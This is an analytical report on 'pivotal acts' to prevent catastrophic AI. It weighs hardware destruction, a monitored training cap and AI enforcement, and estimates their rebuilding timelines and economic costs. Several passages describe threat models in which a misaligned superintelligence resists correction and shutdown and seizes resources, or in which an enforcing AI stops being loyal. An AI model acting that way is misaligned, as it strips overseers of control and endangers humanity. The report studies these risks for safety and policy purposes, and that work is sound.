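# Pivotal acts against dangerous AI: their economic, surveillance and political costs, and whether they require a singleton

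## What pivotal acts and singletons are

A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. In writing about artificial intelligence, it nearly always refers to stopping anyone from building an AI that would destroy or permanently disempower humanity. A singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The two terms arose in separate discussions, but they are related because whoever could stop every dangerous AI project on Earth, and keep doing so, would hold much of the power that defines a singleton.

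### Why one careful developer is not enough

The case for a pivotal act starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, and from the difficulty of alignment, which is making an AI reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) states the case compactly. Developers create a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, rather than by writing in its goals, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will pursue once it is far more capable. An AI with the wrong long-term goal would have reason to resist correction and shutdown, since either would keep it from that goal, and to take resources that people need to live. It would also be very hard to beat. At minimum, MIRI pictures a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who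 think ten thousand times faster than humans, which comes to about two hundred years of thinking a week. MIRI grants that experiments and construction would not speed up by the same factor. The argument applies no matter who builds the system, so a democracy's army would lose control of it just as a private company or a dictatorship would.

If one developer builds no AI, or builds only a safe one, its rivals can still build a dangerous one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He argues that building a weak, safe system would not help, because it would not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The first few developers to reach this capability must therefore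 act within a limited time to stop all the others, and he holds that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do this for them.

States face much the same problem as companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper comes from MIRI, which now asks governments for a worldwide halt, so accepting the argument does not require using an AI to stop other developers.

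*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022) argues against the idea that an AI company should plan to shut down its competitors by force. Andrew Critch, a prominent critic of pivotal acts, still agrees that if the first group to build safe human-level AI lets every other project keep running, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AI that causes human extinction. He disagrees about who should prevent this, and would say that the world, rather than the first group, lets the other projects continue.

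People disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively, but most estimates are far lower. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

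*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different doubt. It accepts that a superintelligence would probably be misaligned, but denies that misalignment plus a vast gap in strength guarantees catastrophe. It considers cases in which humans can no longer punish the AI but rival AIs compete for what humans produce. The bleakest case is an AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. MIRI's reply to a related argument from trade is that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. That reply has force against any AI that can do everything humans do more cheaply. Even if the hopeful cases hold, they mostly save humanity from extinction, and people who survive because an AI finds their output useful have still lost control of their future.

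Even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a great deal of effort and expense on prevention, so none of this requires near-certainty of doom. But that chance would not justify every act proposed as prevention, so it matters what counts as a pivotal act.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, published the entry *Pivotal act* in 2015. The entry established the term's meaning, defining pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This excludes most good deeds, even very large ones, because their effects fade long before then. Raemon writes in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post, that people around him began to discuss the idea only in 2020, and that it spread quickly once MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021. He thinks many of these people picked up the term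 from context and never read the entry.

At first "pivotal" covered disasters as well as good events, so an AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. This caused confusion, because someone who asks how hard a pivotal act would be wants to know how hard it is to save the world, and destroying it may be much easier. In late 2021 usage narrowed to good events that secure a win for humanity or drastically raise the odds of one. Disasters on the same scale became known as "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" covered both.

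Arbital calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch its definition. For example, when a project turns out to matter less than its backers thought, they may argue that it is still relevant somehow. Imagine an AI so restricted that it can output only machine-checked proofs of theorems its makers picked in advance. A backer might call it pivotal because it would advance mathematics, which helps alignment research. But mathematics has many other inputs, and the AI would leave the world in as much danger as before. Grant applicants can stretch the term "AI safety" in the same way. They could apply it to a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an arms race.

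Arbital's entry illustrates the threshold for a pivotal act with a deck of cards. A few cards are aces, which represent superintelligences, and the others represent things like chess programs and voice assistants. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace a fatal one. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up or some card stops the deal. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal, even though the game goes on. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that makes the deal 1 percent slower is not pivotal either. A joker that permanently keeps every ace from appearing would matter enormously, but Arbital does not assume it would be good. A world that can never have a superintelligence also gives up whatever a red ace would have brought.

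Two of the entry's examples of real pivotal acts involve a task AI, which does one limited job rather than running the world by its own judgement. In one, the AI prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. In the other, it scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs the copies on computers at ten thousand times normal speed, so that a century of thinking takes less than four days. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing anyone, and nothing else in the world would be doing what they do.

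Arbital does not count curing cancer or proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as pivotal acts, because neither would resolve the alignment problem. It classes a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as borderline. The entry gives no reason, but one possibility is that a government may watch a technology closely and still fail to stop it, or stop it for a decade and then lose interest.

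One commenter under Raemon's post argued that the concept of a pivotal act puts an artificial threshold in a continuous range of actions and pushes people to think up heroic interventions. The commenter expected AI to be made safe the way nuclear power plants are, with many layers of protection throughout the system. Another commenter replied that one can't tell from rules of thumb about complex systems when a situation is an exception, and that no smooth process leads from the present to safety unless somebody deliberately makes it happen. Raemon conceded part of the objection, suggesting that people who dislike the all-or-nothing frame should drop the term rather than water it down. But he maintained that many helpful-sounding plans, even combined, never end the period of acute danger. It is fair to ask whether any proposal would end it, even if one doesn't accept a sharp line between pivotal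 and merely useful acts. Arbital leaves a wide gap between its 1-point card and its 80-point card, and many actual policies would fall inside it.

The term is now commonly used in a narrower and more alarming sense. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an explainer from the volunteer project AISafety.info, gives the typical meaning as a unilateral action with powerful AI that greatly reduces the risk, usually by delaying AI progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. Unilateral means that a single company or state acts without the consent of the others it affects. Critch criticizes a still narrower case, in which one developer forcibly shuts down all other projects, including through sabotage or threats. In a follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he defines a pivotal act as a single large act that is enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one, and contrasts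 it with change that many institutions bring about together.

Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that people who hear "pivotal act" picture someone letting an AI loose to take over the world. He points out that founding a global institution able to regulate AI effectively would qualify, and so would eating ten bananas in sixty seconds if that somehow kept a misaligned AI from ever running.

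Mayer's reading is more useful for comparing proposals because it leaves open who acts and how. This report therefore uses "pivotal act" in Arbital's sense, applied to preventing a catastrophic AI. The term covers acts by consent or by force, including acts that need no advanced AI. Candidates include hardware destruction (someone destroys AI chips worldwide and keeps others from replacing them), a monitored cap (states agree to limit AI training and check one another's compliance) and AI enforcement (an AI loyal to its operators, or to humanity, stops all rival AI development). Each may or may not achieve what the definition requires.

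### What a singleton is

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrows the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. He uses it for a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. Among other powers, he writes, this agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

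World government is the obvious example of a singleton, but Bostrom's concept is much broader and more abstract. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a friendly superintelligent machine, if nobody else was strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. The machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and go almost unnoticed in daily life. People under a singleton may pursue goals as varied as those of citizens in a liberal state, and they or their elected representatives may decide what it does. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

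In one of Bostrom's examples, a moral code becomes a singleton without any government, person or office in charge. Followers of the code must favour one another. Once enough people accept it and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom counts it as a singleton if it is also detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society.

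All these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems, situations in which every party would be better off if all held back but each has reason to press ahead. Bostrom's first example is dangerous arms races. A race toward superintelligence is clearly such a problem, at least if MIRI is right about the danger.

A singleton can, by definition, prevent any threat to its supremacy, and a hostile superintelligence would be such a threat. A singleton therefore has the power to carry out a pivotal act, whether or not it uses that power well. It is harder to say whether a successful pivotal act must create a singleton. Bostrom observes that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to keep others from catching up, which would be AI enforcement. Mayer argues that any way of keeping the world in a state where no misaligned AI can arise requires a great deal of control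 over the world. But control over AI development is not obviously control over everything. An inspectorate that can close any data centre on Earth but cannot levy a tax or move a border has roughly half of the power Bostrom describes, and it may depend on the states that fund it even for that half.

### Judging a proposal

The first question about a proposed pivotal act is what it would prevent and for how long. Raemon objected that people call a delay of a few years pivotal when nothing will have changed by the time it ends. A delay can still be pivotal if someone has a credible way to use the time, for instance to solve alignment. If a proposal fails this test, there is little need to assess its economic, surveillance and political downsides.

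If a pivotal act can prevent dangerous AI, its costs still need to be assessed, including lost output, the benefits of AI that people forgo, and the surveillance needed for enforcement. It also matters who would resist and by what means. Resistance can undo the prevention and cause a war, so a cost estimate that assumes everyone complies is only a lower bound. Consent matters a great deal because a state that has signed a treaty has less reason to resist than one whose data centres were destroyed without its agreement.

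The last question is what authority remains after the act. Somebody or something will hold the power to keep dangerous AI from being built. Bostrom's two powers suggest asking whether anyone could still remove this authority and how much else it could control.

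## Stating what a proposed act prevents, and for how long

Proposed pivotal acts differ in how much of AI development they affect. The narrowest destroys machines but leaves everyone free to build more. In the widest, an AI watches every developer in the world and stops the dangerous ones. Whether an act prevents a catastrophic AI depends much more on the years that follow than on the first day, when the chips melt or the states sign an agreement.

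### The range of proposals

The most direct proposal is to destroy or disable AI chips, the specialised processors used by the thousand to train and run large models. Nearly all large-scale AI work would stop at once. But the chip factories would still stand, and people would still have the chip designs and the published algorithms. Developers would also keep their trained models, which are stored on ordinary disks. To make the halt last, somebody would have to destroy each new batch of chips or keep the factories from making any. Disabling chips through their software would be gentler than destroying them, but Scher and colleagues point out that an owner can decline to update a chip's built-in software, and that such controls are easy to get around if nobody knows where the chips are.

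Closing the chip factories has the opposite weakness, since it does nothing about the chips already in use. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the AI industry research group Epoch AI, estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This unit is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3. After a closure, the stock of chips would shrink only as they wore out. AI hardware generally lasts several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, though people dispute the exact figure. Meanwhile, researchers could keep improving their algorithms to get more out of the remaining chips. Whoever closed the factories would have to keep them closed and watch for new ones. The same factories make advanced chips for phones and personal computers, so many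 people with no interest in superintelligence would want them reopened.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for a monitored cap on training would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, which is a trillion trillion arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Each can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so sixteen running at half speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The agreement would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

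People could keep using existing models under the cap, and companies could keep building narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But the upper limit is low by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, so neither company could legally train such a model again. After the signing, inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check how their owners use them, potentially for decades. Somebody would also have to monitor the researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, which makes monitoring them more practical than it sounds.

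Mass persuasion would change what people want to build without taking away their equipment. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky considers letting the language model GPT-4 loose on Twitter to argue for scientifically sound views. He thinks this would be "cool" but would not stop a determined laboratory, or some open-source group, from destroying the world a year later. A more ambitious version would be an article that explained alignment so clearly that no one who read it would build a misaligned AI by accident. This might not need a central controller, but the article would have to reach every capable developer, including people who enter the field decades from now, and it would not stop a reader who understood the danger and took the risk anyway.

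Some people already seem to be gambling in this way. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believes others would build superintelligence without him. Both men already know that AI is dangerous, so persuasion seems more useful for winning support for a cap, which would remove Musk's stated reason for joining.

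Uploading researchers would not stop anybody either. At ten thousand times normal speed, the copies of Arbital's fifty researchers would have about 5,000 years of their own time before a rival six months behind caught up. Arbital argues that having this long, instead of rushing the research in a much shorter period, could by itself decide whether humanity gets nearly everything it could hope for or nearly nothing. But the rest of the world could still build a catastrophic AI after the six months unless the copies had solved alignment by then and somebody had used the solution to protect everyone else. The computers would also have to keep running throughout, and the copies would have to stay sane and honest for the whole 5,000 years.

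An AI that polices all other AI has the widest reach, because it could look for dangerous projects directly and adapt to new chips, algorithms and hiding places. Everyone else could do whatever its instructions allowed. It would have to keep running, stay loyal to whoever it served and withstand outsiders' attempts to switch it off, while still accepting correction from its operators. Yudkowsky compares AIs powerful enough for a pivotal act to nuclear reactor cores, which stay safe only while people actively maintain the features that prevent a meltdown. If the police AI stopped being loyal, the world would lose its protection and face a hostile superintelligence at the same time.

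### "Melt all GPUs"

The best-known example of a pivotal act is melting all the world's GPUs (graphics processing units), the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls this "burn all GPUs" and imagines an AI doing it with nanomachines, robots too small to see, which would find the chips wherever they are.

Yudkowsky uses the example of nanomachines burning all GPUs to give a "mild overestimate" of how powerful an AI must be to keep somebody else from destroying the world six months or three years later. He does not recommend the act. The nanomachines would have to work in the open, in an extremely complicated environment, and he thinks aligning an AI that controlled them would be needlessly difficult. He chose the example because every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of ideas that people find acceptable to discuss, and if somebody indignantly objects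 to this one, he can reply that he isn't proposing it. If it weren't an overestimate, he adds, burning the GPUs would be the smallest act that works, and he could no longer deny advocating it.

The example also gives Yudkowsky a test for proposals in alignment research. He asks how a proposal would help to align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. Many clever-sounding ideas fail this test, he writes, because they apply only to systems too weak ever to do this, or because a system that could do it would not be easy to align. Learning by trial and error would not work either, since nobody could fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs before the world noticed. Yudkowsky also rules out a harmless AI, because if the job needed only modest abilities, people could do it today. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped.

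This works well as a measure of difficulty but is hard to assess as a proposal. Yudkowsky does not name the smaller act he would prefer, so a reader can't tell how much less destructive it would be. His argument also depends on other developers continuing to refuse. In the same essay, he writes that powerful actors holding back would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. The agreement that MIRI now proposes comes close to this exception and doesn't need an advanced AI to carry it out.

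A simpler problem with melting all GPUs is that people would build more. They would know how, and they would have strong commercial and military reasons to hurry. To count as a pivotal act, the melting would have to continue. A lasting version might destroy the existing server farms and then keep anyone from connecting even two GPUs until somebody lifted the ban. Engineers might respond by running AI on ordinary processors, or by designing AI chips that the nanomachines did not recognise, so the nanomachines' operators would have to keep revising the list of targets. Meanwhile, the owners of the melted chips, including several governments, would be trying to stop the operators. An AI could not finish this task and then shut itself down, because computer hardware would have to be policed indefinitely.

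### How long rebuilding would take

The delay from a single round of destruction depends on how much of the supply chain survives. Suppose first that somebody destroys the chips but leaves the factories alone. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents came from that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, the factories produced about 33 million H100-equivalents that year. At this rate they could replace everything sold up to the end of 2025 in about seven months. Replacing the 2026 chips as well would take the total to roughly a year, as output is still rising. Buyers would then need between a few weeks and six months to install them.

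Several things could slow this down. The factories depend on computers and customers, and both would be severely disrupted. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Investors would hesitate to spend that much again on equipment that somebody might melt, though a government that feared for its security would hesitate less.

A dangerous project also wouldn't need the whole stock of chips to be replaced. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, or 100,000 every four or five days. Chips can also be installed quickly at a single site. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 H100-equivalents in early September 2024 and 200,000 by the following February. Even 10,000 H100-equivalents running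 at half speed would pass the draft agreement's upper limit in a little over a day, and could complete a run a hundred times larger than that limit in about four months.

Suppose the chip factories are gone as well. To print the finest patterns on advanced chips, a factory needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes (Euronext, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*). The machines arrive more than a year after they are ordered (The Next Web, *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*). ASML shipped 48 in 2025 and planned to ship more than 60 in 2026 (OC3D, *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments*, 2026).

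A rough calculation suggests that this bottleneck is looser than it sounds. Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math* estimates that one machine can print a single layer on perhaps 55,000 silicon wafers a month, and that the newest chips need 20 to 22 such layers. One machine could therefore support about 2,600 finished wafers a month. About sixty chips the size of an H100 fit on a wafer. If half of them work, one machine supports nearly a million chips a year, and sixty machines support far more than the world bought in 2025. The figures come from a little-known website and could easily be off by a factor of two, but the conclusion would still hold.

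Other parts of the industry would probably delay rebuilding for longer. Memory chips were already scarce in 2026, and lithography machines can't be installed until there is a factory to house them. If construction and testing take two to four years, which is typical for an advanced factory, the first new AI chips might appear three to five years after the destruction. A dangerous cluster could follow within months, long before the whole industry recovered.

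Scher and colleagues give a longer figure, writing that a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for advanced AI if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain behind them. The difference is reasonable because the supply chain includes ASML and its suppliers, whose skills are harder to replace than any building. The estimate is also for one country defying an agreement while the others look on, whereas a world that had agreed to rebuild could share the work. Scher and colleagues present the decade's delay as an advantage of a stricter plan than their own. Their agreement lets chips remain, so a state that broke it could move quickly and leave others little time to intervene. They accept this because they are optimistic that good verification, backed by the will to enforce the rules, would be enough.

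### The persistence test

Even a decade helps only if it is long enough. A pivotal act has to hold until people have safe methods for building superintelligence, and it has to hold against new hardware and better algorithms at the same time. This can serve as a persistence test for any proposal. Let H be the largest training run that anyone could complete in spite of the act, measured in FLOP. Let E be the efficiency of the best available algorithms, compared with those in use on the day of the act. And let D be the size of the run that would have produced a catastrophic AI on that day. The act works for as long as

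H × E < D.

On the first day E equals 1, so whether the condition holds depends only on hardware. After that, growth in either factor can break it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so an act that held H at a hundredth of D while research continued would fail after about four years. An act that froze algorithms and let hardware grow would fail about as fast, given that the stock of chips tripled in 2025. Somebody might also discover a way of building AI that needs far less computing power than current methods. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not be robust if this happened, which is one reason it restricts research.

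Nobody knows the value of D, so Scher and colleagues set their limits low, because they consider it much worse to set them too high than too low. They also want the halt to begin before anybody trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, anyone with a copy can run it without training anything, so limits on training won't help. Governments would then have to control which models people run on chips as well as which ones they train, which would be more invasive.

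How long the condition must hold is also uncertain. The draft agreement has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research has a multi-year record of solving its problems and experts agree that the methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project that the whole world can monitor. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they prepare for decades. Governments could end a long halt early more easily than they could extend a short one that is about to expire.

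A more optimistic view is that AI could do the alignment research itself, in which case a short pause might suffice. This was the goal of OpenAI's former Superalignment team and is a key focus for Anthropic's alignment researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the first human-level AIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. They also doubt that anyone could justifiably be confident that the early systems were trustworthy or under control. If the optimists are right, a delay of a year or two could be pivotal, but a delay achieved by melting all the GPUs would leave the automated researchers with no chips to run on.

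Political changes can also end an act. States can withdraw from an agreement, and Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk of keeping the agreement while a secret project builds superintelligence and the risk of abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

### Internal time pressure

An act that stops every rival may still leave the group that carries it out under time pressure. *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, a forum post, calls this "internal time pressure" and makes very generous assumptions to isolate it. In its scenario, a group of people with artificially enhanced intelligence builds a limited AI that permanently removes the threat from all competing projects. The AI also uploads the group, gives its members unlimited time to think and keeps them calm and rational. By majority vote, they can launch a second AI that will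 act on the world by its own judgement. They can also vote to disenfranchise a member.

The group has been improving its enhancement method in steps, testing each new version on only a quarter of its members. After the upload, the newest generation realises that the latest version has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away the newest members' votes, so the newest members have a reason to get the second AI launched at once, while they can still influence its design. They are also the most capable people in the group, so they may well persuade the rest that waiting is dangerous.

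The group might then launch an AI with a goal that nobody has examined properly. People who are good at making an AI pursue a chosen goal may not be good at finding flaws in the goal, just as putting a man on the moon takes different skills from predicting how the project will affect society. The post cites a fairly prominent proposal for combining everybody's wishes into a single goal for an AI. For years, nobody noticed that the proposal gave a great deal of extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

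In the post's second scenario, ordinary people rather than enhanced humans control the limited AI, and a launch needs a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One side has enough votes today, but its share of the population is shrinking every year. It has a reason to launch its preferred AI now and accept the risk of a hidden flaw, because later it won't have the votes to launch anything. A government that could end a ban on superintelligence and expected to lose the next election would be in much the same position.

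In a comment on the post, johnswentworth objected that an act isn't pivotal if it doesn't buy ample time. Martin Randall replied that such an act can still be pivotal, because Arbital's definition also covers acts that drastically improve the odds, such as uploading the fifty researchers. Another commenter suggested that people may not be able to tell in advance whether an act would be pivotal.

Randall is right about the definition. If a nervous majority ends a ban after ten years when it could have lasted thirty, researchers have still gained ten years, which might change the odds a great deal. But the objection shows that people may get to use much less time than the ban could have provided. A proposal should therefore state who could end the ban early and what would keep them from doing so for bad reasons.

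### The three test cases

Three proposals can represent the whole range. Closing the factories is one way to keep people from replacing destroyed chips, so it belongs with hardware destruction. Persuasion is mainly a way to get a cap adopted. Uploaded researchers don't stop anybody from building dangerous AI, so they would eventually need one of the other acts.

**Hardware destruction** means that a company or state destroys or permanently disables nearly all the world's AI chips without the owners' consent, then keeps anyone from replacing them until safe methods exist. AI chips are data-centre processors for AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Phones, personal computers and ordinary servers keep working. Developers keep their trained models but have very little to run them on. The act succeeds only if nobody retains or rebuilds a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, the draft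 agreement's limit outside monitored facilities. If the attacker destroys the chips once but doesn't prevent their replacement, the delay is about a year.

**The monitored cap** follows the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. The United States and China lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every state. Its members ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, supervise those above 10^22 FLOP and keep all larger groups of chips under inspection. They also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, but existing AI stays in use. Members consent to these measures. States outside the coalition face export controls and sanctions, and if these fail, members may disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The coalition can change the thresholds, and it lifts the cap when its members judge that superintelligence is safe to build.

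**AI enforcement** means that one AI, far ahead of all others, finds and stops every project that could produce a catastrophic AI. It is a task AI and does nothing else. People can still use chips for any purpose that doesn't lead to such a project. The AI's operators may be a company, a state or a group of states, or its makers may have built it to serve humanity as a whole. They might act unilaterally or with a mandate from a body such as the United Nations Security Council. The case assumes that the makers have solved alignment well enough for the AI to stay loyal and keep to its task, because otherwise the AI would itself be the danger. Yudkowsky and MIRI think nobody is on course to solve alignment that well in time.

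## Estimating the economic damage

The price of AI chips is a poor guide to the cost of any of the three test cases. The world's stock of AI chips was probably worth less than a trillion dollars at the end of 2026. Closing the factories that make them could cost several trillion dollars a year, because they also make chips for phones and computers. A long hold might cost far more than either amount, if better AI would have brought the economic growth and medical advances its makers hope for.

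### Five kinds of loss

A cost estimate should keep five items apart:

- The replacement value of destroyed equipment is the price of buying the chips again, along with anything destroyed with them.
- The loss to other users falls on people who need the same chips or factories but have nothing to do with superintelligence.
- Lost AI services are the things people can no longer do with AI that already exists.
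- Financial losses include falls in share prices, unpaid loans, and the slump that follows when frightened banks and households stop spending.
- Benefits forgone are whatever better AI would have brought during the years when the act holds it back.

Adding up all five would give too large a total. A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect it to make. If a cloud company loses its AI chips, its shares fall because it will sell fewer AI services. Adding the fall in share value to the value of the lost services would therefore count much of the loss twice. The total should include the lost services and any further damage the fall causes, such as the failure of a bank that had lent against the shares. Some of the fall may not be a loss to the world at all, since the profits may go to a competitor.

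Equipment and services overlap in the same way, because a chip is worth what people will pay for its work. If the owner buys a new chip after a year, the loss is the price of the new chip plus the value of a year's service. If nobody is ever allowed to replace it, the loss is the value of all the work it would have done, minus the running costs. That sum already includes the price of the chip.

### The chips and the money behind them

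The rows for 2022 to September 2024 in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* add up to about 5 million H100-equivalents at a price of about $115 billion, or $23,000 each. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so $15,000 per H100-equivalent is a reasonable guess for the whole stock. At that price, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost $300 billion to replace. If factories produced another 33 million in 2026, as the earlier trend implies, replacing them all would cost about $800 billion.

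Spending in 2026 offers a rough check. At $15,000 each, that year's 33 million would have cost about $500 billion, about half of the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies were spending on AI chips and data centres. That share is plausible because the chip price excludes servers, networking and buildings, which Epoch AI describes as a substantial extra cost. The $800 billion estimate could easily be wrong by half in either direction. It may be too high because older chips are worth less to their owners than the new ones that would replace them, or too low because prices would jump if every owner tried to buy at once.

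Most of the direct loss would fall on a few rich companies. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The savings on electricity would be very small. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted 15 million H100-equivalents and estimated their power draw at over 10 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads roughly double that, so at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour the annual bill would be about $12 billion.

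In the short run, stopping the investment would do more damage than losing the chips. A trillion dollars of investment is about 0.9 percent of a year's world output, and builders, electricians and chip engineers would lose that income until they found other work. The loss would shrink as they began producing other things. American GDP would fall by less than American spending, because many of the chips are imported and GDP excludes imports.

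### Lost services and falling shares

AI chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, as Epoch AI notes, but the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest goes to less visible uses. Google and Meta, for instance, divide their chips between their own laboratories, cloud customers and other AI applications, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Destroying the chips would therefore hurt many firms that have never trained a large model.

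The value of these services is hard to estimate. Customer spending understates it, because someone who would have paid $50 for a service that costs $20 loses $30 of value when it disappears. Investment gives a second way to estimate it. If $800 billion of chips last five years, they must bring in $160 billion a year to cover their purchase price, before electricity, buildings and staff. OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. A few hundred billion dollars a year is therefore a fair guess at what investors expect existing AI to be worth. The actual value would be lower if the boom is a bubble and higher if users get much more from AI than they pay for.

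The shares at risk are worth far more than the chips. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts the market value of the ten largest customers of TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, at $14 trillion. The largest American technology companies make up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500. If TSMC's ten largest customers lost 40 percent of their value, their shareholders would be $5.6 trillion poorer on paper. Much of that figure would count the lost chips and services a second time, because share prices already include what investors expected them to earn. But pension funds hold these shares and lenders accept them as collateral, so a sudden crash could also cause a recession that hurts firms that have nothing to do with AI.

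### What losing Taiwan's chips would cost

Nobody has published an estimate of what it would cost to close the world's advanced chip factories. The nearest comparison is a crisis over Taiwan, which makes 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that run programs. Bloomberg Economics modelled two such crises, each cutting the island off for a year. A war between the United States and China would cost $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of world output, in the first year. A Chinese blockade without a war would cost nearly $6 trillion, or 5.3 percent.

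The blockade is the better guide to hardware destruction, because lost chip supplies cause most of its damage. It cuts the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips by 62 percent and of less advanced ones by 31 percent. Bloomberg Economics assumes that factories can't work around a missing chip, so output falls about as far as chip supply does. Production of smartphones and other advanced electronics drops by 60 percent, and production of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. The economists then trace the effects on suppliers, such as the metal firms that sell to carmakers, and add new tariffs between China and the West and a moderate shock to financial markets. To avoid double counting, they include only the larger of two shocks to each industry, the lack of chips or the lack of export customers.

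In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops completely, fighting closes ports across East Asia, and Taiwan's own economy shrinks by 40 percent. A chip shortage alone would not cause these losses, so destroying hardware would cause them only if it started a war.

The results depend heavily on how easily firms can do without the missing chips. Stockpiles would reduce the damage, but Bloomberg Economics expects them to run out within weeks. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely during the war, the loss would exceed 15 percent of world output. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone "Win" a Taiwan Conflict?* cites a much lower, conservative estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that chip-using industries would lose about $1.6 trillion in a year-long blockade. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Rhodium's covers fewer kinds of damage.

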